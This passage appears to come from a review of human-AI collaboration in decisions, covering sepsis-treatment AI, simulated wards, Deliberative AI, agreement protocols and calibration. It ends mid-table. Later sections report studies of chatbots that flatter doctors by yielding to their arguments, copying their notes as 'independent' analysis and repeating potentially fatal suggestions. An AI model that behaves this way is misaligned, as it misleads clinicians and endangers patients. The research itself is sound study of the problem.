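Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the guidelines, which recommend fluids first and vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. When the AI recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one of them was "rapidly losing faith" in it. Judging advice by whether it matches the guidelines is risky, because a clinician who dismisses every departure from them will reject the system's improvements along with its mistakes. Some evidence suggests that early vasopressors help certain patients, and a system that only repeated the guidelines would add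 little.

The clinicians also discussed what evidence would persuade them, and their proposals differ considerably in strength. Two asked for a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides which patients' doctors receive the advice. Two others would have compared outcomes between patients whose doctors accepted the advice and patients whose doctors refused it. That comparison could mislead, because the negotiators deferred to the system more readily when patients were stable, and those patients would probably have done better anyway. Another clinician might be convinced by a system that matched 95% of that clinician's own past decisions, but a close match would show only that the system resembled the clinician, including in any mistakes. Of the three, the trial comes closest to warranting trust in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because a worse system would tend to produce a worse result.

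A trial of AI advice on sepsis treatment can't show much unless clinicians follow the advice, but they won't follow it until a trial supports it. They may also follow only part of it. If doctors give the recommended fluid but delay the vasopressor, their patients receive a treatment that neither the AI nor the doctors would have chosen alone. The trial could still show whether offering the advice helps patients, but not whether the advice itself was good.

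Imperial College London's protocol, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, describes an observational study in four British intensive-care units to check that the software runs reliably. According to *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026), hospitals had not adopted any AI system that recommends sepsis treatments, partly because of concerns about bias and partly because the systems did not fit how experts make these decisions.

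### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

The 2023 study had no right answers, so it could not show whether clinicians kept the good parts of the advice and dropped the bad ones. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) approached this question by writing the advice themselves and making some of it dangerous.

Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors worked in a mock ward with a mannequin, a paper chart, a vital-signs monitor, a screen for the AI's advice and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six sepsis patients. For each patient, the doctor prescribed hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor, read the AI's advice, and prescribed again. The doctor then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

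Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were extreme over- or underdoses. In one unsafe case, the patient had infected, leaking heart valves and the advice was to increase the vasopressor dramatically. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time, according to a companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*.

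Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice because it also counts doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior colleague's opinion.) They let through 71% of the safe advice and 17% of the unsafe advice, a gap of 54 percentage points. The gap for bare advice in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment was about 1.5 points. The gaps are not strictly comparable, since a doctor may disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous enough to stop. The doctors were also experts looking for extreme errors.

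The doctors' own prescriptions are less reassuring. Festor and colleagues measured how far each doctor's doses moved towards the AI's, as a fraction of the original gap. This fraction did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor could therefore refuse to let a machine give an unsafe dose and still prescribe something closer to it than they had first planned. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which might catch the error in a real hospital.

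The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. They looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations on that screen, which included the data that had most influenced the advice and the predicted change in the patient's risk of death. They also did not look significantly more often at the chart, the monitor or the patient. Perhaps they could see at a glance that the dose was extreme, so they did not need an explanation. Explanations might be more useful when an error is subtler, but doctors would also have less reason to look at them.

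In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script with three attempts to change the doctor's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 doctors kept their decision. The other two, both junior, had intended to stop the unsafe advice, but the nurse persuaded them to let it through.

### Deliberative AI: a system built to answer

The clinician who wondered about urea needed a system that could discuss one part of its recommendation. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built such a system, Deliberative AI, in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*. They tested it on decisions to accept or reject applicants to a graduate programme. Each applicant has ten attributes, such as grade point average (GPA), test scores and the strength of the recommendation letters, and the decision-maker and the system can discuss each one separately.

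The design borrows the idea of weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact favours one conclusion over another. In its classical form, with acceptance and rejection as the two possible conclusions, it is:

**weight of evidence = log [ P(fact, if accepted) ÷ P(fact, if rejected) ]**

If a GPA of 3.6 is twice as common among accepted applicants as among rejected ones, learning that an applicant has a 3.6 doubles the odds of acceptance. If an excellent letter also doubles the odds, the two facts together quadruple them, as long as they are independent within each group. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a decision-maker can weigh each fact separately and add up the results.

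Ma and colleagues also add up contributions, but in a simpler unit, the percentage points by which each attribute raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission. The person enters these numbers with sliders. The AI's numbers come from SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each input.

Two programs produce the AI's side of the discussion. A small prediction model, which the researchers trained on fictional but realistic applicants, supplies the opinions and statistics. An LLM (GPT-3.5) interprets what the person types and writes the replies. The system uses both because the prediction model can't converse and an LLM on its own might invent evidence.

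Suppose an applicant has a GPA of 3.6 from a middle-ranked university. The person assessing the application sets all ten sliders before seeing the AI's opinions, and puts the effect of the GPA at −5 points. The prediction model's estimate is +13. (Ma and colleagues use these two values to illustrate a disagreement.) The 18-point gap is above the 15-point threshold for a conflict, so the system points it out and invites the person to defend the −5 or question the +13.

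The person replies, as one participant did, that middle-ranked universities may give higher grades, so a 3.6 is less impressive than it looks. The LLM classifies the message as a claim about how two attributes, GPA and university rank, affect each other. Ordinary program code uses that label to select which statistic to compute, such as how a 3.6 compares with the grades of other applicants from universities of the same rank. The LLM then receives the statistic, the prediction model's assessment of the GPA, and the model's overall decision, and writes a reply that must be consistent with all three.

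The LLM also scores the person's argument on nine criteria, including relevance, evidence and logic. The average becomes a strength *S* between 0 and 1. The prediction model's uncertainty *U* is also between 0 and 1. The AI's new opinion is a weighted average of the two sides' current opinions:

**new AI opinion = [(1 − *U*) × AI's opinion + *S* × person's opinion] ÷ [(1 − *U*) + *S*]**

With *U* at 0.4 and *S* at 0.6, both opinions have equal weight, and the AI's figure for the GPA falls from +13 to +4. A weaker argument, with *S* at 0.2, would lower it only to +8.5. The AI's estimate of the applicant's overall chance falls by the same amount, 9 points in the first case and 4.5 in the second. The person then decides, without a formula, whether to move their own slider, leave it alone or continue the discussion.

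This rule lets the AI concede part of its case, but it has weaknesses. *S* depends on the LLM's rating of how well the person has argued, and a well-argued position can still be wrong. The AI's opinion can move only towards the person's, so a mistaken argument that scores above zero moves it in the wrong direction. The formula doesn't guarantee that the two sides end up closer to the truth, unlike some mathematical protocols for settling disagreements, which do so under certain assumptions. It does limit how far the AI can give way when it is certain, whereas an ordinary chatbot may concede too easily.

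The discussion also leaves the prediction model unchanged. The model is linear, and a plain linear model gives a GPA the same value whatever university it comes from. The person argues that this value should depend on the university. The system can respond by lowering one number for one applicant, but it will start from the same assumption with the next. Many arguments don't concern the data. In a pilot with 30 people, about a third of participants' statements came from personal experience or belief, such as the view that a statement of purpose shows who the applicant really is.

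### What the discussion changed

Ma and colleagues recruited 174 people in the United States who had been admitted to graduate school, and kept the 153 who passed attention checks. Each person judged four applicants. One group of 54 worked alone. Another 51 made a prediction, saw the AI's prediction with a chart of how much each attribute contributed to it, and then made a final decision. The remaining 48 used Deliberative AI.

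| | Prediction with chart | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (overreliance) | 65% | 47% |
| Did not follow the AI when it was right (underreliance) | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 7 | 5.52 | 4.47 |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

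All these differences are statistically significant except the one in underreliance. People who saw the chart followed 71% of right predictions and 65% of wrong ones, a gap of 6 points. With Deliberative AI they followed 68% and 47%, a gap of 21 points. These rates, like those in Marusich and colleagues' experiment, are not quite R1 and R2, but they suggest that discussion helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

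Participants' comments fit this interpretation. Of the 48 who used Deliberative AI, 21 said the discussion helped them spot problems with the AI. The researchers knew that the prediction model was biased, adding 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracting 4 for those from Asia. Fifteen people noticed and challenged biases in the AI's opinions. Thirteen were unsure why or how the AI's opinions changed during the discussion, and one suspected that it was simply programmed to respond to the user's judgements, which was partly true.

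People who used Deliberative AI were not significantly more accurate than people who worked alone. They also moved only a median of 8.5% of the distance from their first estimate to the AI's, compared with 54% for people who saw the chart. Much of the advantage over the chart may therefore have come from people sticking to their own judgement when the AI's advice was poor.

The prediction model was right about 80% of the time on applicants it had not seen before, but the researchers deliberately chose cases that were hard for both people and the AI, where each was right only about 50–55% of the time. They reasoned that deliberation is hardly worth the effort when either side already does well. The AI was right half the time on the four cases in the experiment, so people lost little by distrusting it.

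If the AI were more accurate and the rates in the table stayed the same, Deliberative AI's lead over the chart would shrink. Compared with the chart, it would prevent 18 errors for every 100 wrong predictions and add 3 for every 100 right ones. Its lead would fall from about 7 or 8 points to about 1 when the AI was right 80% of the time, and would disappear at about 86%. The rates would probably change, since people who discuss a case with a more accurate AI should find fewer faults in it. But the experiment never varied the AI's accuracy, so it can't show whether people would have trusted a better system more. Jacovi and colleagues would use that test to judge whether the trust was warranted.

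It is also hard to tell which part of the system helped. Deliberative AI made people weigh every attribute, showed them statistics that the other group didn't have, and took seven times as long. Any of these might have improved decisions even without a conversation. The extra effort also had a downside, because people were less satisfied with Deliberative AI than with working alone. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, describes the same trade-off in earlier research, where interventions that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance but people tend to like them less.

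### Support without a recommendation

An AI can also comment on the user's own reasoning instead of making a recommendation. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in a simulated investment task. Twenty-one people, most of them experienced investors, each built a portfolio from 31 funds and revised it twice, once with RecommendAI, which listed funds to buy or sell, and once with ExtendAI, which had them write out their plan and then inserted comments into the text. When one participant planned to buy only one of two biotechnology funds, ExtendAI commented that the funds had different focuses and that holding both would spread the risk.

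With ExtendAI, 23% of the final trades were not in the person's original plan. With RecommendAI, 45% of trades came from the AI's suggestions. Both assistants led to slightly more diversified portfolios, with ExtendAI's a little more diversified across countries and RecommendAI's across industries. The sample was small and the researchers ran no significance tests, so these differences are only suggestive. Diversification is only one aspect of a good portfolio, and the task had no correct answer from which to calculate R1 and R2.

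More people felt confident with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI before they saw how their investments had performed (86% compared with 67%), but fewer were satisfied afterwards (43% compared with 67%). Eleven people preferred RecommendAI and ten preferred ExtendAI. Those who preferred ExtendAI often said that it left them in control. Others found its comments too vague to act on.

When an adviser starts from the user's reasoning, the user may look only for confirmation. One participant admitted looking for sentences in the feedback that confirmed the plan. People who had already worked out a detailed plan tended to defend it, while those still making up their minds got more from the comments. The same thing could happen with Deliberative AI, which has people commit to a view on ten attributes before the discussion starts. They may have resisted its opinions partly because they were attached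 to their own.

The most direct later evidence on whether AI systems should make fewer recommendations also comes from sepsis treatment, and it favours making them. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) first compared an AI system's advice with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The AI improved on the doctors' decisions overall but did significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most need help.

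Sivaraman and colleagues then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical-care physicians, with one of three types of advice. None of the three types involved a discussion like the one in Deliberative AI. This time the researchers could judge partial acceptance, because they had experts score the possible combinations of treatments for each patient. A physician who changed one part of a wrong recommendation could therefore be judged right.

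Physicians who received a plain recommendation chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Those who received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in 42.9%. The researchers think that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment, and that they then improved on the advice by adapting it.

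## Agreement protocols: the mathematics of settling a disagreement

Deliberative AI's formula doesn't guarantee accuracy, but since the 1970s economists and computer scientists have studied exchanges that do offer guarantees, under certain assumptions. In an agreement protocol, two parties who have seen different evidence take turns stating an estimate, such as the probability that a shadow is cancer. Each revises its estimate in response to the other's, and they stop when the estimates are close enough. Neither gives reasons, so each can learn about the other's evidence only from the estimates.

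### Why rational parties can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved the theorem that started this work. It concerns two people with the same prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and revises those probabilities by the rules of probability theory. (Statisticians call someone who reasons this way a Bayesian.) If their revised estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know both estimates, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

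Aumann's example uses a coin of unknown bias. Two people who consider every bias equally likely each toss it once in private. If one gets heads and the other gets tails, the first puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3 and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Agreement can take longer than that. Aumann's paper also contains a puzzle about four equally likely states, which is easier to follow as a story about scans. Suppose shadows come in four equally common kinds, A, B, C and D, and that A and D are cancer. The doctor can tell whether a shadow is A or B, or C or D, but can't narrow it down further. The software can only separate D from the other three. The doctor knows what the software can distinguish, and the software has the same information about the doctor. Today's shadow is an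 A.

| Turn | Estimate | What the other party can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 50% | Nothing, since the doctor would start at 50% for either pair |
| Software | 33% | The shadow isn't a D, which the doctor already knew |
| Doctor | 50% | The shadow isn't a C. If it were, the software's 33% would have ruled out D for the doctor, who would have dropped to 0% |
| Software | 50% | Only A and B remain, and one of them is cancer |

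The doctor moved the software's estimate by 17 points just by repeating a number. The repetition was evidence because the doctor would have changed the number if the shadow had been a C.

Each party could have worked out the other's opening estimate before the exchange began, and they would still have disagreed, which is why the theorem requires common knowledge. At the start, the software's information does not rule out a C, and a doctor looking at a C would not know whether the software's estimate was 33% or 100%.

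The proof starts with the set of possibilities that remain open once the estimates are common knowledge (A and B in the example). The doctor's possible findings divide this set into parts, and the doctor's estimate must be the same in every part, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. That estimate is the cancer rate within each part, so it is also the rate in the whole set. By the same argument, the software's estimate equals the rate in the whole set, so the two estimates are equal.

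Aumann saw that this fits badly with ordinary life, where people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. They may have different priors, or each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. For example, a doctor might think that software is biased against some patients.

### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two such people will reach agreement after finitely many exchanges if the number of possible states is finite. The conversation could still be absurdly long. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson disproved his initial conjecture that it would be. Such a delay would have explained why honest, rational people disagree.

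Aaronson relaxed the goal from exact agreement to estimates within a margin ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Two Bayesians with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to reach this goal. For agreement to within 10 percentage points with 90% probability, ε and δ are both 0.1 and the limit is 1,000 messages. The limit does not depend on how much the parties know. Instead of sending their estimates, they can say whether these are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what an onlooker who had followed the conversation would estimate. This increases the number of messages only by a constant factor.

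The paper also shows how strange these conversations would be. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that it is 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average. It might be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she has no reason to expect him to go up only to 10% or 15% out of politeness.

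Few people argue with such expectations, and nobody can do all the calculations. Aaronson showed how parties with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians, but the method's running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which makes it impractical.

### Calibration in place of perfect reasoning

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) obtain nearly the same guarantee from a much weaker assumption. Their example is a doctor working with a predictive model. The model has learned from far more patients than the doctor will ever see, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each case, the model gives an estimate, the doctor replies with their own, and they alternate until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Then both learn the true outcome and go on to the next case.

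The two parties need not share a prior or reason perfectly, but their estimates must be calibrated. Calibration here is a property of forecasts, not of trust: of all the shadows to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of cancer, 70% turn out to be cancer. Collina and colleagues require a stronger version, called conversation calibration. For the doctor, it is:

**Among all cases in which the software's last estimate was *v*′ and the doctor replied with *v*, the share that turn out to be cancer is *v*.**

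This condition must hold separately in each round of the conversation, and the software must also meet it on its own turns. The full definition groups similar estimates and allows small errors. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets the condition automatically.

A doctor cannot meet this condition just by being stubborn or deferential. Suppose a doctor answers 60% for every shadow, but 75% of the shadows are cancer when the software's estimate was 80%, and 45% are cancer when it was 40%. The doctor may be right on average but is wrong in both groups. A doctor who always repeats the software's estimate also fails, unless that estimate was already calibrated. To meet the condition, the doctor must give each estimate the weight that its record supports. If the software got worse, the doctor would have to rely on it less to keep meeting the condition, as warranted trust in Jacovi and colleagues'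 sense also requires.

The proof relies on the estimates becoming more accurate while the parties still disagree. In 100 cases where the software estimated 80% and the doctor replied 60%, 60 of the shadows are cancer, because the doctor is calibrated. An estimate's squared error is the square of its distance from the outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). The software's average squared error is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, and the doctor's is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The improvement, 0.04, is the square of the gap between the two estimates, 0.2.

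In general, when a reply differs from the previous estimate by at least ε, the average squared error in those cases falls by at least ε². If more than a share δ of all cases are still in dispute, the average over all cases falls by more than δε² in that round. The average can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds. After that many rounds, the parties have agreed in all but a share δ of cases.

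With ε and δ at 0.1, each round of widespread disagreement removes at least 0.001 of error, which gives a limit of 1,000 rounds. Real conversations should be shorter, because a calibrated forecaster's average squared error on a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.25. Once the doctor has replied, about 250 such rounds would therefore reduce the error to zero. Long conversations are also worthwhile under this guarantee, since each extra round of disagreement makes the estimates more accurate.

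The parties can also exchange recommended actions instead of numbers. They agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is within ε of the best available, on a scale where outcomes are worth between 0 and 1. The calibration condition then refers to the actions each party recommends, and the limit falls to about 1/(εδ), or roughly 100 rounds. The limit is lower because each round of disagreement now raises the average value of the decisions by an amount proportional to ε rather than ε².

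Engineers can make the software's side of this work with any model. Collina and colleagues keep the model's first estimate and add a procedure that chooses its later ones. For each round and each range of the doctor's replies, the procedure tracks how past cases turned out and corrects itself. They prove that a number of cases proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³) is enough, which is a billion when both are 0.1, ignoring constant factors. A radiologist who read 100 scans a day, 250 days a year, would take 40,000 years to read that many. This bound covers even cases chosen by an adversary, so ordinary cases might require far fewer.

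### Agreement without the answer

Two parties can satisfy all these conditions and still agree on an estimate that is nearly useless. Suppose a patient has a disease exactly when one of two genetic markers is present without the other. Each marker is present in half of all patients, independently of the other. The doctor has the test result for one marker, and the software has the result for the other. Either test alone leaves the chance of disease at 50%, whatever its result, so the doctor and the software both estimate 50%. Both estimates are perfectly calibrated, and the protocol ends at once. The two results together would have shown for certain whether the patient had the disease.

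*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives this example in abstract form, with two random bits in place of the markers. The example is a good argument for letting advisers and decision-makers exchange evidence as well as conclusions, because the doctor could settle the matter by reporting the test result, while no number of further estimates would help.

Exchanging recommended actions can lose still more information. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) construct an example in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, which can be retold as a decision about a biopsy that is worthwhile only if the chance of cancer is above 50%. The doctor has two findings and the software has one. The doctor's first finding puts the chance at 70%. The software's finding, which is informative only in combination with the doctor's first, lowers it to 55%. The doctor's second finding,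 which is informative only in combination with the other two, lowers it to 45%.

If the two parties exchange probabilities, the sequence is 70%, 55%, 45%, and they correctly decide against a biopsy. If they exchange recommendations, the doctor and the software both recommend a biopsy, and the discussion ends. The doctor never learns that the software was close to recommending against one. Across all the combinations of findings in this example, parties who exchange recommendations reach the wrong decision a quarter of the time. The lower limit on rounds for actions therefore has a drawback as well as an advantage, because parties can reach agreement quickly by leaving out relevant information.

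Frongillo and colleagues showed in 2023 that agreement does combine what the parties know when they are Bayesians whose information consists of substitutes. Roughly, this means that one party's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Two scans of the same shadow are usually substitutes, while the two genetic markers are the opposite, since each is worthless alone but decisive with the other.

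*Collaborative Prediction* generalises this with a weak-learning condition. Whenever a rule based on the parties' pooled evidence predicts better than always giving the average rate, some rule based on one party's evidence alone must also do so, if only slightly. The markers fail this condition because together they predict the outcome perfectly, but neither helps at all by itself.

When the condition holds, the final estimates can be as accurate as the best of the rules that use the pooled evidence, even though the parties never share their evidence. Each party must stay calibrated, and in every group of cases defined by the last two estimates, its predictions must also be at least as accurate as the best available rule that uses only its own evidence.

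The paper proves that even without that condition, the estimate that Bayesians with a common prior agree on is at least as accurate as the best linear rule for the pooled evidence. A linear rule adds up a fixed number of points for each finding, as many clinical risk scores do. The guarantee doesn't help with the markers, because the best linear rule there always estimates 50%.

According to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), both of these conditions also imply that a fixed number of bits would be enough for the parties to find a good action. The value that agreement on an action can guarantee shrinks exponentially as the number of bits required grows, so the guarantees are strongest for disagreements that a short message could have settled.

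### Do people and AI systems meet the conditions?

The Bayesian theorems assume that both parties report their real estimates, which may not be true. Aaronson mentions people who defend opinions for sport, as school debaters do, and an adviser may have aims of its own. Calibration offers some protection, since it rules out estimates that are consistently too high or too low, but a calibrated adviser can still withhold evidence. For example, software that gave the average cancer rate as its opening estimate in every case would be calibrated, but the doctor would learn nothing from that estimate about the particular patient.

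Collina and colleagues' protocol also requires feedback on the true outcome of every case. Doctors often get none on the patients they send home, so outcomes will be missing most often for the shadows that both parties considered harmless. Without feedback, people are often poorly calibrated. Even with it, a doctor who used only ten different estimates, in reply to ten from the software, would have to stay calibrated across 100 combinations in each round.

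Better calibrated software won't necessarily solve this. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 people estimated the probability that images showed blast cells, which are immature blood cells. They learned the right answer after each judgement in the first phase, saw an AI's predictions in the second, and had no feedback in the third. Different groups saw only the AI's classifications, its original probabilities or recalibrated ones. The finding in the title suggests that improving the software's calibration can worsen the user's, but the protocol needs both to be well calibrated.

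LLMs don't meet the conditions reliably either. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested how LLMs revised their beliefs in response to arguments from a prosecution or a defence. Large models came fairly close to Bayesian updating, and small ones less so. All of them departed from it in predictable ways, even when prompted to update as Bayesians.

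Shi and colleagues tested conversation calibration itself, with pairs of AI agents solving six-by-six mazes. Each agent in a pair saw a different half of the squares, and the two exchanged four rounds of messages before each move. The researchers compared agents that sent a recommended move with agents that sent a probability for each possible move. They used four OpenAI models, all now superseded.

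The probabilities did no better than recommended moves for three of the four models and only slightly better for the fourth, although they should have helped. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each probability using the previous agent's message. With these corrections, the average share of mazes solved after four rounds at least doubled for every model.

Some of this improvement came from a simple pattern in the task and had little to do with subtle uncertainty. The correct move was down or right 97% of the time, so the correcting program could learn to discount any other move. For GPT-5.4-nano, one of the smaller models, a crude rule that replaced "up" or "left" with an even split between "down" and "right" worked about as well as the full correction. For GPT-5, the full correction did slightly better than the crude rule after several rounds.

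In the same study, the researchers tested sycophancy. They trained small models on the mazes, then distorted the models' probabilities to make them overconfident and pull them towards the previous message. The share of mazes solved fell from round to round. A correction based on both the previous and current messages reversed nearly all of the decline. This suggests that designers could correct for an adviser's tendency to give way, if they have enough cases with known answers to measure it.

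A result from Shi and colleagues complicates the lesson of the genetic markers. When two of the models passed on their full responses, including the reasoning, the agents solved almost no mazes, even though one of those models, GPT-5.4-nano, could solve more than 85% of them when shown the whole maze. Sharing evidence helps only if the recipient can use it, and a long message can be harder to use than a number.

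### Protecting the person's judgement instead

In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) object to making agreement the goal. Agreement protocols treat the person and the AI as equals, but the person is accountable for the decision and chooses whether to consult the AI, how far to trust it and when to stop. The paper's alternative assumes nothing about how the person reasons.

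In each round, the person lists the answers that seem possible, and the AI returns its own list. Users limit how often two kinds of error can occur. Counterfactual harm occurs when the person's list contains the right answer but the AI's does not. A failure of complementarity occurs when neither list contains it. Suppose a doctor lists two harmless explanations for a shadow on a scan. The AI should rarely drop one of them if it is correct, and should usually add cancer to the list if that is the cause.

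The AI includes an answer if it seems probable enough, with separate thresholds for answers the person has proposed and answers they have not. After each case, the system learns the right answer and adjusts the thresholds, which over time keeps both kinds of error close to the chosen limits. The adjustment has to continue because people change in response to the AI. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) had already described this problem for a single exchange. For example, a doctor who learns which patients the AI assesses well may start to propose longer or shorter lists for them, and thresholds based on the doctor's earlier lists will no longer fit.

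Noorani and colleagues tested the method on a picture-reasoning task with human participants, and on medical diagnosis with an LLM in place of the doctor. In both tests, the error rates stayed near their limits, and changing the limits changed the accuracy of the final decisions in the expected direction.

The evidence from people is the more useful of the two, since LLMs can be poor stand-ins for people in a discussion. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) had LLMs re-enact human group discussions. The simulation was first tuned on 400 of the groups to match how often discussion had improved people's answers (35.8% of the time). On the 100 groups held back for testing, the LLMs reached more consensus than the people had.

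Noorani and colleagues' guarantee covers less than the agreement theorems do. It limits how often the right answer is missing from the AI's list, but the doctor must still choose from it. A doctor who began with the right diagnosis can switch to a wrong one even when the list includes both. The method also depends on learning the right answer after each case, as Collina and colleagues' protocol does.

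## What chatbots do when a doctor disagrees

In an agreement protocol, each party learns from whether the other changes its estimate, because different evidence would have produced a different reply. This stops working if one party yields to pressure. Suppose a doctor tells a chatbot that the shadow on a scan is harmless, and the chatbot withdraws its recommendation for a biopsy. If it would have withdrawn the recommendation whatever the scan showed, the doctor has learned nothing about the shadow but may well feel more confident. A chatbot that never withdraws a recommendation is just as uninformative, and the doctor has no way to correct it.

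Sycophancy can come from the way companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots under pressure from patients, describes this as a risk of rewarding approval instead of correctness. It mentions an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model endorsed users' implausible claims.

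### When the chatbot sees the doctor's notes

A chatbot can give way to a doctor's opinion just by reading it, before any argument begins. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published with expert discussion. They tested eight models in 21 variants, which differed in how much step-by-step reasoning the model did. Each variant listed the three to seven most likely diagnoses and the next steps to take, once from the case description alone and once with a doctor's notes added. The researchers instructed it to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the doctor.

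One set of notes came from the published discussion and included the right diagnosis among several possibilities. With these notes, the share of runs in which the model and the doctor had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. The share with at least three next steps in common rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The right diagnosis appeared on the model's list 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and every variant improved.

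For a misleading set of notes, the researchers deleted the right diagnosis and replaced the sensible next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The right diagnosis then appeared 5.4 points less often than without any notes, averaged over all 21 variants, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of them. GPT-4o had the largest fall, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. The notes omitted the right diagnosis but didn't argue against it, so the doctor's other suspicions presumably took its place on the list.

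The gain from good notes is hard to interpret, because a model that only copied the doctor's list would also have included the right diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues estimated how much the models copied by subtracting the overlap that existed before the models saw the notes. They could not tell how much of the accuracy gain came from copying, and they consider this unavoidable whenever the notes contain the answer. All 21 variants also ranked the right diagnosis first more often. Copying alone would not explain this unless the order of the doctor's list, or the tests the doctor proposed, revealed the right diagnosis.

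The researchers also tested GPT-4o, but no other model, on 92 sets of real notes that 28 clinicians had written about six cases in an earlier trial. The share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. The clinician had missed the right diagnosis in 25 of the 92 sets, so misleading notes are a realistic worry.

A doctor who finds their own suspicion on the chatbot's list may count it as a second opinion when the chatbot only copied it from the notes. Lopez and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary sycophancy because open agreement is easier for a doctor to notice than an "independent" analysis that has borrowed from the notes.

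The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how much harm each misleading next step could do. Over 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

Hospitals could reduce the problem without retraining the chatbot by getting its opinion before showing it the notes. They could also run each case many times and discard any next step that appears in half of the runs or fewer. On average, models repeated 32.1% of potentially fatal suggestions without this filter and 5.3% with it, but the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful suggestions.

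A third remedy was to add a sentence to the notes saying that the doctor was not confident in them. With misleading notes, GPT-5 had included the right diagnosis 65.1% of the time, down from 75.5%. The added sentence eliminated this drop without reducing the benefit of good notes. This is surprising because the sentence was added to good and bad notes alike, so it did not indicate which to believe. Perhaps it led the model to assess each suggestion instead of adopting the whole list. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions.

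### When the doctor argues

Lopez and colleagues then tested open disagreement. In runs where the right diagnosis was on the model's list, they asked the model to choose one diagnosis. The doctor then argued for the right diagnosis if the model had chosen wrongly, or for a plausible wrong one if it had chosen correctly. In both cases, the doctor gave five supporting reasons that fitted the case.

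The results give the adviser's equivalent of R1 and R2, the rates at which it accepts right and wrong corrections. They also show how much a doctor can learn from the chatbot's response. Suppose a doctor thinks they have a 50% chance of being right. GPT-5 without step-by-step reasoning gives way 86.4% of the time when the doctor is right and 45.7% when the doctor is wrong. If it gives way, the doctor's chance of being right rises to 86.4 ÷ (86.4 + 45.7), or 65%. The last two columns of the table apply this calculation to each model.

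| Model | Gives way when doctor is right | Gives way when doctor is wrong | Chance doctor is right if it gives way | Chance doctor is right if it holds firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% | (almost never happens) |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% | (almost never happens) |
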